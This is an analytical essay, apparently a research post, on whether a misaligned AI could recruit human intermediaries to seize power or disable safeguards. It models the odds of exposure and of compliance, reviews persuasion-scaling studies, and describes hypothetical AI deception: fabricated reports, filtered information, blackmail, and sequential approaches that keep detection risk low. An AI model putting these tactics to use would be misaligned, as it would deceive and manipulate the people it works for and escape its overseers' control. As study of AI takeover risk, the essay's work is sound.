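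This reply shows that people will act against their interests without knowing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still applies when people do know, because none of these participants knowingly made a choice that was bad for them. An AI could still get people to act against their interests if each request looked harmless, such as a request to approve one more user of a computer system. It would have a harder time persuading a general to order troops into the capital, since no cover story could make that look routine.

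## Discovery by others and what follows

A cover story that convinces an engineer that a request is routine must also convince everyone else who sees the result. Colleagues, auditors, the police and the company that runs the AI can find out what an intermediary is doing, even if the intermediary suspects nothing.

### How intermediaries come to light

People around a spy notice things, but this achieves little unless someone in authority acts on what they report. In 1996 a colleague of Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, told a security officer that he suspected her of working for Cuba. The officer interviewed her but took no further action, and she kept spying until the FBI arrested her in 2001, 16 years after she began. Robert Hanssen's brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, reported suspicions about him in 1990, and the bureau did nothing. It identified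 Hanssen a decade later from a file it had bought from a former Russian intelligence officer.

Money is easier to trace than a change in behaviour. Investigators caught Aldrich Ames in 1994, after nearly nine years of spying, partly by matching his bank deposits to his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. An AI that relied on persuasion alone would leave no payments to trace, which is an advantage over paying people. But its messages may survive on the person's phone, in backups and on the servers of the company that runs the AI, whereas a Stasi Romeo could make his case over dinner and leave no record.

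People who refuse an approach may also report it. According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, an advocacy group called Build American AI offered Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who writes about political groups that pay influencers, money to spread warnings about Chinese AI, and she exposed the whole campaign in WIRED. An AI could choose its candidates more carefully, but it might also approach many more of them. If it approached 1,000 people to find one devoted helper, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it, there would be a 63 percent chance of at least one report.

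Audits can expose an operation without help from the people inside it. The International Burke Institute described itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI first investigated some AI-written social media posts that promoted the institute, then checked a sample of 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Russia-linked ChatGPT accounts over ‘covert influence campaign’*). *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Brandt) reports that the institute's list of affiliates included at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations experts, none of whom had heard of it. A phone call to one of them could have raised suspicion, but the website had been up for 18 months when OpenAI exposed it.

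AI companies can also see patterns that local observers miss. In September 2026 Anthropic exposed a network of about 70 fake news sites, which it attributed to a French advertising agency. The sites had published at least 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A fact-checker in Kinshasa told Global Voices that his team had not recognised the operation's full extent (*Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed*, 2026). Local journalists struggle to get reliable electricity and internet access, and most of the tools for analysing such campaigns cost money.

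This kind of monitoring has gaps. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that operators increasingly use several AI models, so each company may see only part of what they do. It also describes an operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier disruption. More importantly, all these cases involve a company watching people who misused its AI. An AI with its own plan would be trying to deceive the company too, and if it ran on servers outside the company's control, the company would have no conversations to read.

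### The arithmetic of exposure

Each additional intermediary, and each additional month, gives others another chance to find out. If every intermediary has a probability p of coming to light in any month, and the AI uses n of them for T months, the chance that at least one comes to light is

**P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nT)**

The table shows the result after one year.

| Chance per person per month | 1 intermediary | 5 intermediaries | 20 intermediaries |
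|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6% | 21% |

With 20 intermediaries and a monthly risk of 1 percent each, the chance of exposure passes 50 percent in the fourth month. With a risk of 0.1 percent, this takes almost three years. An AI benefits from having many candidates to choose from, but each person it uses raises the chance of exposure.

The formula assumes that the risks are constant and independent, but in practice they tend to be correlated. Twenty intermediaries in lax organisations may all escape notice, while one alert auditor may find several at once. The formula also gives the chance of a first discovery, which need not end the plan. Spy services keep their recruits apart so that a captured one cannot name the others, and an AI could do the same. But the AI would still be talking to every intermediary, so anyone who obtained its records could identify them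 all.

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for people working on behalf of an AI. The best-known attempt to estimate something similar comes from the physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, who wanted to know how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. If N people know the secret, and each has a probability p of giving it away in any year, on purpose or by accident, the chance that it has come out after t years is

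**L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])**

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had reached a 50 percent chance of failure by the time it came out.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US mass surveillance of internet users | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
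| Unsound forensic evidence from the FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

With the lowest of these values, a conspiracy could include at most 1,257 people for its risk of exposure to stay below 5 percent over ten years. A faked moon landing that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would be 95 percent likely to be exposed within 3.7 years.

At the lowest of these values of p, an AI with 20 intermediaries would have only a 0.08 percent chance of exposure in ten years. But Grimes deliberately counted far more people than could have known each secret, to be generous to the conspirators, and this lowers p. In the surveillance case, he counted the entire staff of the National Security Agency, 30,000 people. If only the FBI's 28 hair analysts had known about the forensic problems, the same calculation would give a p of about 0.44 percent a year, and 20 intermediaries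 would have a 57 percent chance of exposure in ten years.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because Grimes could study only secrets that came out, and people whose secrets have not come out may be more discreet. Grimes acknowledges this but thinks the inflated headcounts outweigh it. The model also leaves out discovery by outsiders, which would add to the risk.

The model also has two mathematical flaws. First, it caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know, so even a secret shared by a billion people would take three years to become 95 percent likely to fail. Without this cap, a faked moon landing would reach that point in 1.8 years instead of 3.7. Second, when conspirators die off, Grimes's curve for the chance of failure rises for a few decades and then falls, although the chance that a secret has already come out cannot go down. The cap makes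 little difference for a group of 20. The uncertainty over who counts as a conspirator matters far more, and because of it an AI could learn little from the model about its own chances.

### Intermediaries who know very little

An AI could reduce the number of intermediaries able to betray it by telling them less. Russia has taken this approach in Europe, where its recruiters use messaging apps such as Telegram to hire people for small acts of spying and sabotage. In December 2023 a Polish court convicted 14 members of a ring whose jobs included placing cameras along railway lines used to carry aid to Ukraine. In March 2024 Dylan Earl, a young man in touch with Russia's Wagner Group over Telegram, organised an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. His messages became evidence against him, and he received a 17-year sentence.

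Cases like these show that police can catch amateurs hired in this way, but not how often, because nobody has a reliable count of those who got away with it. The recruiters also lose little from an arrest, because they are usually out of reach in Russia and can hire someone else. The same would be true of an AI that used strangers to run errands. It would lose much more if an official it had spent a year cultivating and could not replace were discovered.

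In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a more elaborate Russian operation in Latin America. The Social Research Center presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. Its head, Mia Clark, did not exist. Lautman reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that Russian operators used Clark's name to hire researchers, pay their salaries and direct their work, and that the centre published more than 60 articles. OpenAI said the evidence suggests the local employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith (quoted in Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

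The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, and these reports discussed salaries and decisions to hire and fire people. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, OpenAI concluded from the reports that the Russians probably controlled the centre, rather than merely working for it or watching it. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the operators had been looking for a shortcut, and that it helped get them caught.

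This is good evidence that a false flag can keep a group of people working for a principal they know nothing about, and that employees who don't know the secret cannot leak it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years. But the researchers were doing ordinary work for a salary, and most of what they produced seems to have been original research that carried no risk for them and gave them no reason for guilt. The operation did not need them to be loyal to Russia, and it would have learned little about their loyalty if it had needed it.

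The same operators also posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools to tell them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian news outlet reported that one such event took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operators said they had also used a fake official address to get schools in Ecuador to swear loyalty to the president and to Erik Prince, the former head of the military contractor Blackwater. According to Glavcom's *Від фальшивих листів до аудіофейків*, OpenAI found local media reports that matched the story and a denial from the education ministry. If the operators' account is accurate, these schools obeyed a message that appeared to come from their superiors, and the operators didn't need a long relationship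 or a clever argument.

Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on its six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread, the first time it had given that score to an operation it disrupted. OpenAI also warned against taking the operators' accounts of their success at face value. In some reports, the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so their superiors in Russia had a principal-agent problem too.

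### When the intermediary becomes a witness

Discovery hurts a persuader most if the intermediary changes sides. For example, once the campaigner who leaked the pipeline survey learns who asked for it, refusing already outscores obeying by at least 9 points to 7. If anger and shame then raise the burden of obeying from 3 to 5, and the gain from deviating rises from 6 to 9 because prosecutors offer leniency, refusing scores 14.

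To keep this person through threats alone, the AI would have to raise the expected penalty for disobeying from 2 to 9. It might manage this if they had already committed a serious crime that it could threaten to reveal. The intermediary would then be acting under blackmail, and Burkett's warning that coerced spies tend to do only enough to avoid punishment would apply. A promise of leniency would also weaken the threat, because prosecutors would already know about the crime.

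A witness who had talked with an AI for months could hand over the whole conversation. This would be much better evidence than most deceived people have, and investigators could search for similar messages sent to other people. The AI would also struggle to explain it away, though it might claim that the witness had forged the record.

Even a witness who is willing to speak can be ignored. According to Grimes, Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the problems at the FBI laboratory, wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which they ignored. People raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, but the scandal did not break until 1972. An AI with influence over the officials who receive complaints could lengthen such delays, but it would have less control over a witness who went to a journalist.

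### When institutions and the public react

An institution that finds one compromised person usually looks for others. Suppose one of an AI's 20 intermediaries has been discovered, and the AI needs the other 19 for six more months. If each has a 1 percent risk of discovery per month, the AI has a 32 percent chance of reaching the end without losing another. If new audits double that risk, the chance falls to 10 percent. Tighter rules can also make intermediaries less useful, for example by requiring a second signature on anything they approve.

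Institutions react unevenly, however. Besides the research centre, OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation that had invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, told NPR it was reviewing its submissions process. Another, Daily Kos, said its staff do not review community posts before publication. Its community rules forbid pretending to be someone else, but the fake journalist's posts were still up when KJZZ carried the story.

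The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit in 2025 provoked a stronger reaction. The researchers finished the experiment before telling the moderators of r/ChangeMyView about the AI accounts, and the moderators told the forum's users that April. Many users were furious. Reddit banned the accounts, threatened legal action, and later announced plans to do more to verify that users were human. The university's ethics committee gave the lead researcher a warning and said it would review such experiments more strictly. The researchers decided not to publish.

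The experiment is useful evidence about backlash because the people involved had not agreed to take part, which is also why it was objectionable. But the outcry was directed at the researchers and the university over deceit and consent, and it does not show whether the people the accounts had persuaded returned to their old opinions. Those people also learned the truth because the researchers told them, which an AI with a secret plan would not do.

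Exposed meddling by foreign governments is a closer comparison, because the meddler is an outsider with its own aims. In *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (2020), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks used survey experiments to test how Americans would react to learning that a foreign country had interfered in an election. Respondents were more likely to condemn the interference, lose faith in democracy and want retaliation when the foreign country had helped the other party rather than their own. Even modest interference divided respondents along party lines, and they rejected a military response even when their own party was the target.

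If people react to an AI in the same way, members of one party would criticise an AI that secretly helped the other, while some of those who benefited would defend it or at least look away. But people may be less forgiving of an AI, because a voter can see a foreign government as an ally with compatible interests and may find it harder to see a deceptive machine that way. The experiments also asked about imagined events, and people may react more or less strongly to real ones.

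Public reaction to a real AI incident was strong, although it involved hacking rather than persuasion. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, senators held a hearing on rogue AI, the Federal Trade Commission began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. The newsletter thezvi cites a poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. It also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that the importance voters attached to AI had risen as much in one week as in the previous year.

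Another cause of that rise was a warning from Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI could kill everyone. He gave it as he resigned from Anthropic, and it drew over 100 million views in a day, according to Obsolete. Even after the rise, Shor ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. The episode suggests that the public can turn against AI quickly, but it is weak evidence about how people would respond to one official's secret dealings with a chatbot.

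### When exposure changes little

A persuader can survive exposure by letting an intermediary take the blame. A watchdog group found that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used fake AI journalists to smear critics of the industry. The political fund allied with Build American AI said a vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the engagement. An AI working through a company or front organisation could likewise let it collapse and start another. But while a government or political fund keeps operating after a scandal, people can retrain an AI or shut it down if they realise it was responsible and still control the computers it runs on.

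Some intermediaries would stay loyal, as the embassy translator seems to have been to her Romeo even at her trial. Others would keep quiet because they were ashamed, had profited from the arrangement or feared prosecution. An AI could also prepare an explanation in advance. If it had told the campaigner that opponents would try to discredit their work by blaming an AI, the campaigner might dismiss a true accusation as the lie they had been told to expect.

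The most serious limitation is time. Many of these cases lasted for months or years before anyone outside knew about them.

| Case | Time before exposure | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich experiment | About four months; already over | The researchers told the moderators |
| Iranian fake journalists | At least 15 months | OpenAI's monitoring |
| International Burke Institute | About 18 months after its website appeared | OpenAI's monitoring |
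| Aldrich Ames | Nearly 9 years | A search for a spy, helped by bank records |
| Ana Montes | 16 years | A colleague's suspicion and a later FBI search |
| Tuskegee study | 25 years after it became unethical | A whistle-blower |

The table covers only cases that became known, so it leaves out any secrets that people still keep. It also leaves out attempts that failed at once, such as the offer to Lorenz.

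How much a delay in discovery helps an AI depends on what it is trying to do. Someone who has to influence policy for years risks discovery throughout, while someone who has to switch off a safety monitor once may risk it for only an afternoon. At a monthly risk of 1 percent, an AI that needed one person for one month would have a 99 percent chance of going undetected. If the act could not be reversed, a witness who came forward the following month would be too late. The AI would still have to find that person and win them over without anyone noticing, which could take far longer than the act. If this took two or three years, as it sometimes did for the Stasi, the AI would face about a 21 to 30 percent chance of exposure from that one person at the same monthly risk, before it had asked for anything.

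## What a much stronger persuader would change

The Stasi sometimes spent two or three years winning over a source. An AI that could do it in a week would run much less risk of discovery along the way, so greater skill would help it avoid detection as well as persuade. Greater skill would help less where the limits come from people and their circumstances rather than from today's AI systems, as with an official whose husband asks questions or a commander who lives on the wages of soldiers who don't exist.

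### How far persuasion could go

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user trevor1 suggests that a superintelligence could find a combination of 50 to 200 words that would convince more than 30 percent of people that wild animal welfare is really important. Both could be right, because most people lose nothing by adopting a new opinion, and persuading 30 percent of people falls far short of persuading everyone.

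A scheme from online debates about AI risk sorts persuaders into five levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Reason to expect it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Below human | Persuade less well than a decent salesman | Chatbots seem to have got this far already | People know it is a machine and can close the laptop |
| 2. Ordinary human | Match the best car salesman at a local dealership | AI gets far more training in persuasion than most people do | A salesman can offer a test drive, and an employer can offer money and status |
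| 3. Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause | A few humans have done it | Those leaders depended on their circumstances and on wide publicity |
| 4. Hypnotic | Far outdo any human, by tailoring a leader's appeal to huge numbers of people or by getting people to act wholly out of character | An AI can talk to everyone at once, and people do sometimes act out of character | Close tailoring may add little, and hypnosis seems to need willing subjects |
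| 5. Complete control | Trigger any act the body is capable of | For any act, some state of the brain would produce it | The brain may be too chaotic to predict, and conversation carries too little information |

The doubts about the fifth level are strong. A persuader that can only communicate has to infer a person's state of mind from what they say and do, then change it with words, sounds or pictures. People can behave alike while their brains differ, just as two computers can show the same screen while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one computer will generally fail on the other. Researchers have triggered seizures in rats by shining light on particular neurons, but they first had to make the neurons sensitive to light and expose the brain. Triggering a seizure also takes much less precise control than making someone walk across a room and pick something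 up.

To control people without shared interests, an AI would need only roughly the power of a charismatic leader, but over the particular people its plan required. Rasputin had great influence over Russia's last tsar and tsarina, largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. People who resented that influence murdered him. An AI could look for people as desperate as the tsar and tsarina, but it could not count on the head of a given agency being one of them.

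The scheme's author would be surprised if persuasion went beyond the first version of the fourth level, a charismatic leader who can tailor the appeal to each of a great many people. This is a judgement rather than a finding. Current AI doesn't fit neatly into any one level, because it beats champion debaters in short text conversations but is still less persuasive than an ordinary professional by Linch's broader definition.

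### Whether more intelligence would help

AI's present lead seems to come mainly from how much information it supplies, and adding more brings diminishing returns. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasive effect rose with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. The restricted AI made about 12 such claims per conversation and the unrestricted AI made 37. The unrestricted AI's effect was 4.2 percentage points larger, or roughly 2.6 points per doubling.

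To double its effect of about 13 points, the AI would need to double its number of claims five more times, to about 1,200. At the same density, the reader would have to read about 60,000 words, the length of a short novel. This extends the trend far beyond the data, but it shows that the reader would run out of time long before the AI ran out of claims.

A more intelligent AI could choose better claims rather than make more of them. The human results suggest that this kind of skill matters, but within a fairly narrow range. Random laypeople moved listeners by 4.7 points on average, and the highest estimate for any one person, a coached debater, was 9.9. The statistical method pulls extreme estimates toward the average, so the true range may be wider.

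Experiments on model size also show diminishing returns. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 models write 720 short messages on American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable values a model learns in training) was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points. Going from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion would therefore help as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion. Larger models did better mainly because their messages were more often coherent and on topic. The best models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they had little left to gain from it.

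Conversations leave more room for improvement than single messages. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a message from it. Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in the computing used for training added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. At that rate, a model that moved people 12 points would need about 35 million times as much computing to move them 24. Among models that AI companies had trained for release, the effect of size was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

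How developers trained a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would persuade best. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o, but added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a small model that, after training on explanations of why one tweet was more persuasive than another, outdid models like GPT-4 at making texts more persuasive.

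Combining the best model, instructions and training would have moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who began by disagreeing, the estimate was 26.5. These are substantial gains, but they come from single conversations about policy with models from 2025 or earlier. In the later contest with expert persuaders, some newer systems without special training in persuasion moved people by about 13 points. The two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups, so comparing their results doesn't measure progress, but the results don't suggest a sudden leap in persuasiveness.

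Developers could train persuasion much harder than this if they had enough listeners to practise on, and simulated listeners cost little to run. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes training in 120 simulated scenarios, with software that checked the listener's state of mind after every exchange. The trained persuader also did well with simulated listeners that were not in its training. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), which also used simulated people, stronger models kept improving over six exchanges while weaker ones levelled off, and smaller ones sometimes repeated themselves. If that holds for real people, a persuader's intelligence may matter more in a long relationship than in a 14-minute chat.

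Persuaders in *Ψ-Bench* did significantly better when they could see the simulated client's full profile, but there is reason to doubt that this advantage would carry over fully to real people. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about real participants, it added less than half a point to the persuasive effect on average. Simulated people may respond to tailoring in ways that real people don't. However, an assistant could learn much more about someone in a year than the few facts those models got from a questionnaire.

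Training for persuasion can also increase fabrication. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were rewarded only for shifting a listener's beliefs, their fabrications rose to more than four times the previous level. In the *Levers* experiments, telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the fabrications may be a by-product of the training rather than a reason it works. They would matter more to an AI that needed an official for years, because the official might later discover that they were false.

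Better technique may also affect people's actions less than their opinions. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the choice of strategy made much less difference to whether people signed than to what they thought. They suggest that the main difficulty in getting people to act may be getting them to engage at all.

These trends describe improvements in what AI already does, so they would not reveal in advance a method of persuasion that only a much more intelligent system could discover. But the measurements so far point to gradual gains, and someone who expects such a method has to argue from the general power of intelligence instead.

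### A few people in the right places

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* presents the strongest case that gradual gains would be enough. It responds to a friend of its author, who thinks that competition for power leaves few easy openings and that people, unlike broken software, notice strange events and resist anyone who finds an opening. The essay replies that some dictators have kept power for life, and that an AI backing several candidates could wait for an opening. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and much of his advice to followers was about how to destabilise a stable society.

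Dictators show that one person can gain control of a state, but not that persuasion alone is enough. Their followers often had grievances and ambitions of their own, and the dictators also used pay and fear. People also remember the few who succeeded much better than the many who failed, so the well-known cases are a poor guide to the odds of success.

The argument is stronger when applied to the head of an AI company. People in that position tend to expect good things from AI, and like anyone else they are biased toward what they helped to create. The essay points out that such a company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and could carry spyware, and that its chatbots reach almost a billion people. An AI that won over the chief executive would not need to persuade the company's thousands of employees, because they would follow the executive's instructions as usual, out of habit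 and because they are paid to.

The executive might not need to be loyal. A commenter imagines a persuasive AI that cannot yet run the world without people. It would convince everyone that AI safety had been solved, speed up the building of robots, and take over once it no longer needed human help. An executive who already wanted to believe this and stood to profit from it would cooperate out of self-interest.

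Employees would follow ordinary orders more readily than strange ones. Engineers told to release a new product would probably do it, but if they were told to hide spyware in it, some would ask why, and a few might go to the board or the press. An AI that had persuaded an executive to serve it would therefore have a great deal of influence over decisions that look like normal business. For anything else, it would still need the cooperation of people it had not persuaded.

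### Trust earned by being useful

Cody Rushing thinks it is wrong to picture a persuasive AI as a salesman. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, Rushing imagines a politician who once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, which led to $40 million of emergency repairs, and who has listened to the AI since. The AI now reports that a longtime adviser is secretly working against the politician. The chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often absent, a think-tank report criticises the adviser's record, and constituents write to demand something the adviser opposed. The AI fabricated the report and some of the letters. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI gives only the weakest arguments.

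The AI in this story doesn't need unusual eloquence, because it has been right so often and controls much of what the politician reads. That control could defeat some of the protections that work in experiments. A rival cannot argue back if the AI leaves the rival's message out of the daily summary, and a politician who consults several sources may be hearing from the same AI each time. Rushing expects such an AI to convince people only of things slightly outside what they would normally accept.

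One commenter replied that human technical advisers are in a similar position. They know more than the politicians they advise, and many exaggerate the dangers in their own field or have political biases. They have influence, but politicians don't simply do as they say, and democracies have survived them. Rushing answered that human advisers reach fewer decision-makers, and that politicians still do most of the important thinking themselves. An AI that was also an assistant, a researcher and a filter for incoming information could take over much of that thinking. The commenter accepted that people would be tempted to defer to an AI this capable, but thought it misleading to call such deference persuasion.

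The disagreement over the word matters because deference has a different basis from loyalty. Suppose that 99 of every 100 recommendations from an AI are good, and the official cannot tell which one is bad. A good recommendation is worth g to the official, and the bad one costs L. Following all of them is worthwhile as long as

**0.99 × g ≥ 0.01 × L, or L ≤ 99g**

A sensible official could therefore keep following an AI that occasionally betrayed them, as long as no betrayal did more than 99 times as much harm as ordinary good advice does good. But the AI would have to give real help 99 times for each betrayal. The official would also have good reason to treat high-stakes advice differently, for example by asking independent experts before dismissing an adviser or moving troops.

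Usefulness of this kind partly restores shared interests. The official wants sound bridges and good forecasts, and for 99 recommendations out of 100 the AI has to share those aims or act as if it did. The official follows the advice for their own reasons, so nobody has to watch them, and they might even make some personal sacrifice if the advice seemed worth it. However, the arrangement would fail if an equally useful rival assistant showed the official where the first one had lied. It also gives the AI no control over an official who can see that a request goes against their own aims.

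### How reliable each person would have to be

Plans that need several people to comply are much harder to carry out than plans that need only one. If a plan needs n people and each independently complies with probability r, the chance that they all comply is r^n.

| Chance that each person complies | All of 5 | All of 10 | All of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
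| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A persuader that could get 95 percent of people to comply would be extraordinary by current standards, but a plan that needed ten people to all comply would still fail about 40 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would fail about 10 percent of the time. If each of the ten had to comply on ten separate occasions, even 99 percent reliability would give the plan only a 37 percent chance of success. The last few percentage points may also be the hardest to gain, since the people who hold out longest are likely to have the strongest reasons for refusing.

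Decisions are often not independent. If all ten people believe the same cover story, they may all comply, which would make success more likely than the table indicates. They may also all stop when one of them discovers the truth.

The odds are much better for an AI that can use any one of several people. If ten people could do the job and each had a 30 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. But if the AI approaches all ten, an average of seven will refuse, and they will know about the approach. If each person who refused had a 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be about 52 percent.

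Approaching them one at a time and stopping at the first success would reduce the average number of refusals to about 2.3 and the chance of a report to about 19 percent. This is slower, but the delay would matter little to a persuader that needed only a short conversation with each person. The persuader could also reduce the risk by testing people with harmless requests first, so that those who refused would have little to report.

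Moderate improvements in persuasion therefore help most with jobs that many people could do. If each person's chance of agreeing rose from 30 to 60 percent, an AI that needed any one of ten people would see its chance of success rise from 97 percent to nearly 100 percent, and it would meet fewer refusals before finding someone who agreed. An AI that needed all ten would still succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

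### Adding pay, threats and real benefits

An AI with other resources would not have to rely on persuasion alone. In *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, describes opening a market that they promised to try very hard to settle as "NO". Other users had a month to talk them into "YES". The market's creator thought they had an 80 percent chance of holding out.

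Cat pictures, play money and threats of bad ratings all failed to persuade them. They eventually chose "YES" after users pledged about $4,000 to charity and one user sent daily messages, met them in person and explained that he had a side bet with his son. They concluded that bribery works much better when combined with other kinds of persuasion. They also noticed that each side pushed harder when the other did, though a commenter pointed out that peer pressure often has the opposite effect, drawing more people to the side that is already pushing.

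This was a game with one participant, who could decide what counted as being persuaded, and the commenter who mentioned peer pressure thought the price was low. But it raises the question of whether an AI that bribed someone would have persuaded them, since anyone with the same amount of money could make the same offer. An AI's advantage would be in finding out what each person wanted and getting them to accept less. The market's creator had earlier said that $10,000 in new donations would certainly be enough, and settled for less than half of that, though they might have accepted $4,000 alone.

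In the running example, persuasion alone would have to raise s, the value the intermediary places on the outcome, from 1 to 16 to secure a costly, unobserved and contested act. If the AI could check the result and pay 8 points for it, an s of 8 would be enough. If the person would also lose 4 points' worth of help by walking away, s would need to be only 4. These incentives greatly reduce how much persuasion has to achieve, but Kelman's experiment with schoolchildren suggests that generous pay might make conviction harder to create.

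| Means | Tasks it could support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion alone | A single cheap act that looks harmless, or unpaid work by sympathisers | The effect fades, and others can argue back |
| Persuasion and pay | Errands and skilled work with results the AI can check | Payments leave a trail, and a rival can pay more |
| Persuasion and threats | A specific act that the AI can check, usually over a short period | People do as little as they can and have a reason to become witnesses |
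| Persuasion and real benefits | Long service that calls for judgement | The person can refuse when their aims and the AI's diverge |

Threats and pay work best when the AI can see whether the person has done what it asked. Petraeus got results from Iraqi leaders partly because he withheld money over decisions that anyone could check. Threats and pay are not much use for directing an official's day-to-day judgement. Real benefits work better for that, because an official whose position, reputation or policies gain from the AI's help has reason to use their judgement well without supervision.

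An AI would probably need more than one of these methods to win over a general who could order troops into the capital. Argument might convince him that the government was about to fall, and a promise of high office might make the risk seem worthwhile. He would then have his own reasons for wanting the plan to succeed, but the AI would be relying on him not to use the troops for something he wanted more.
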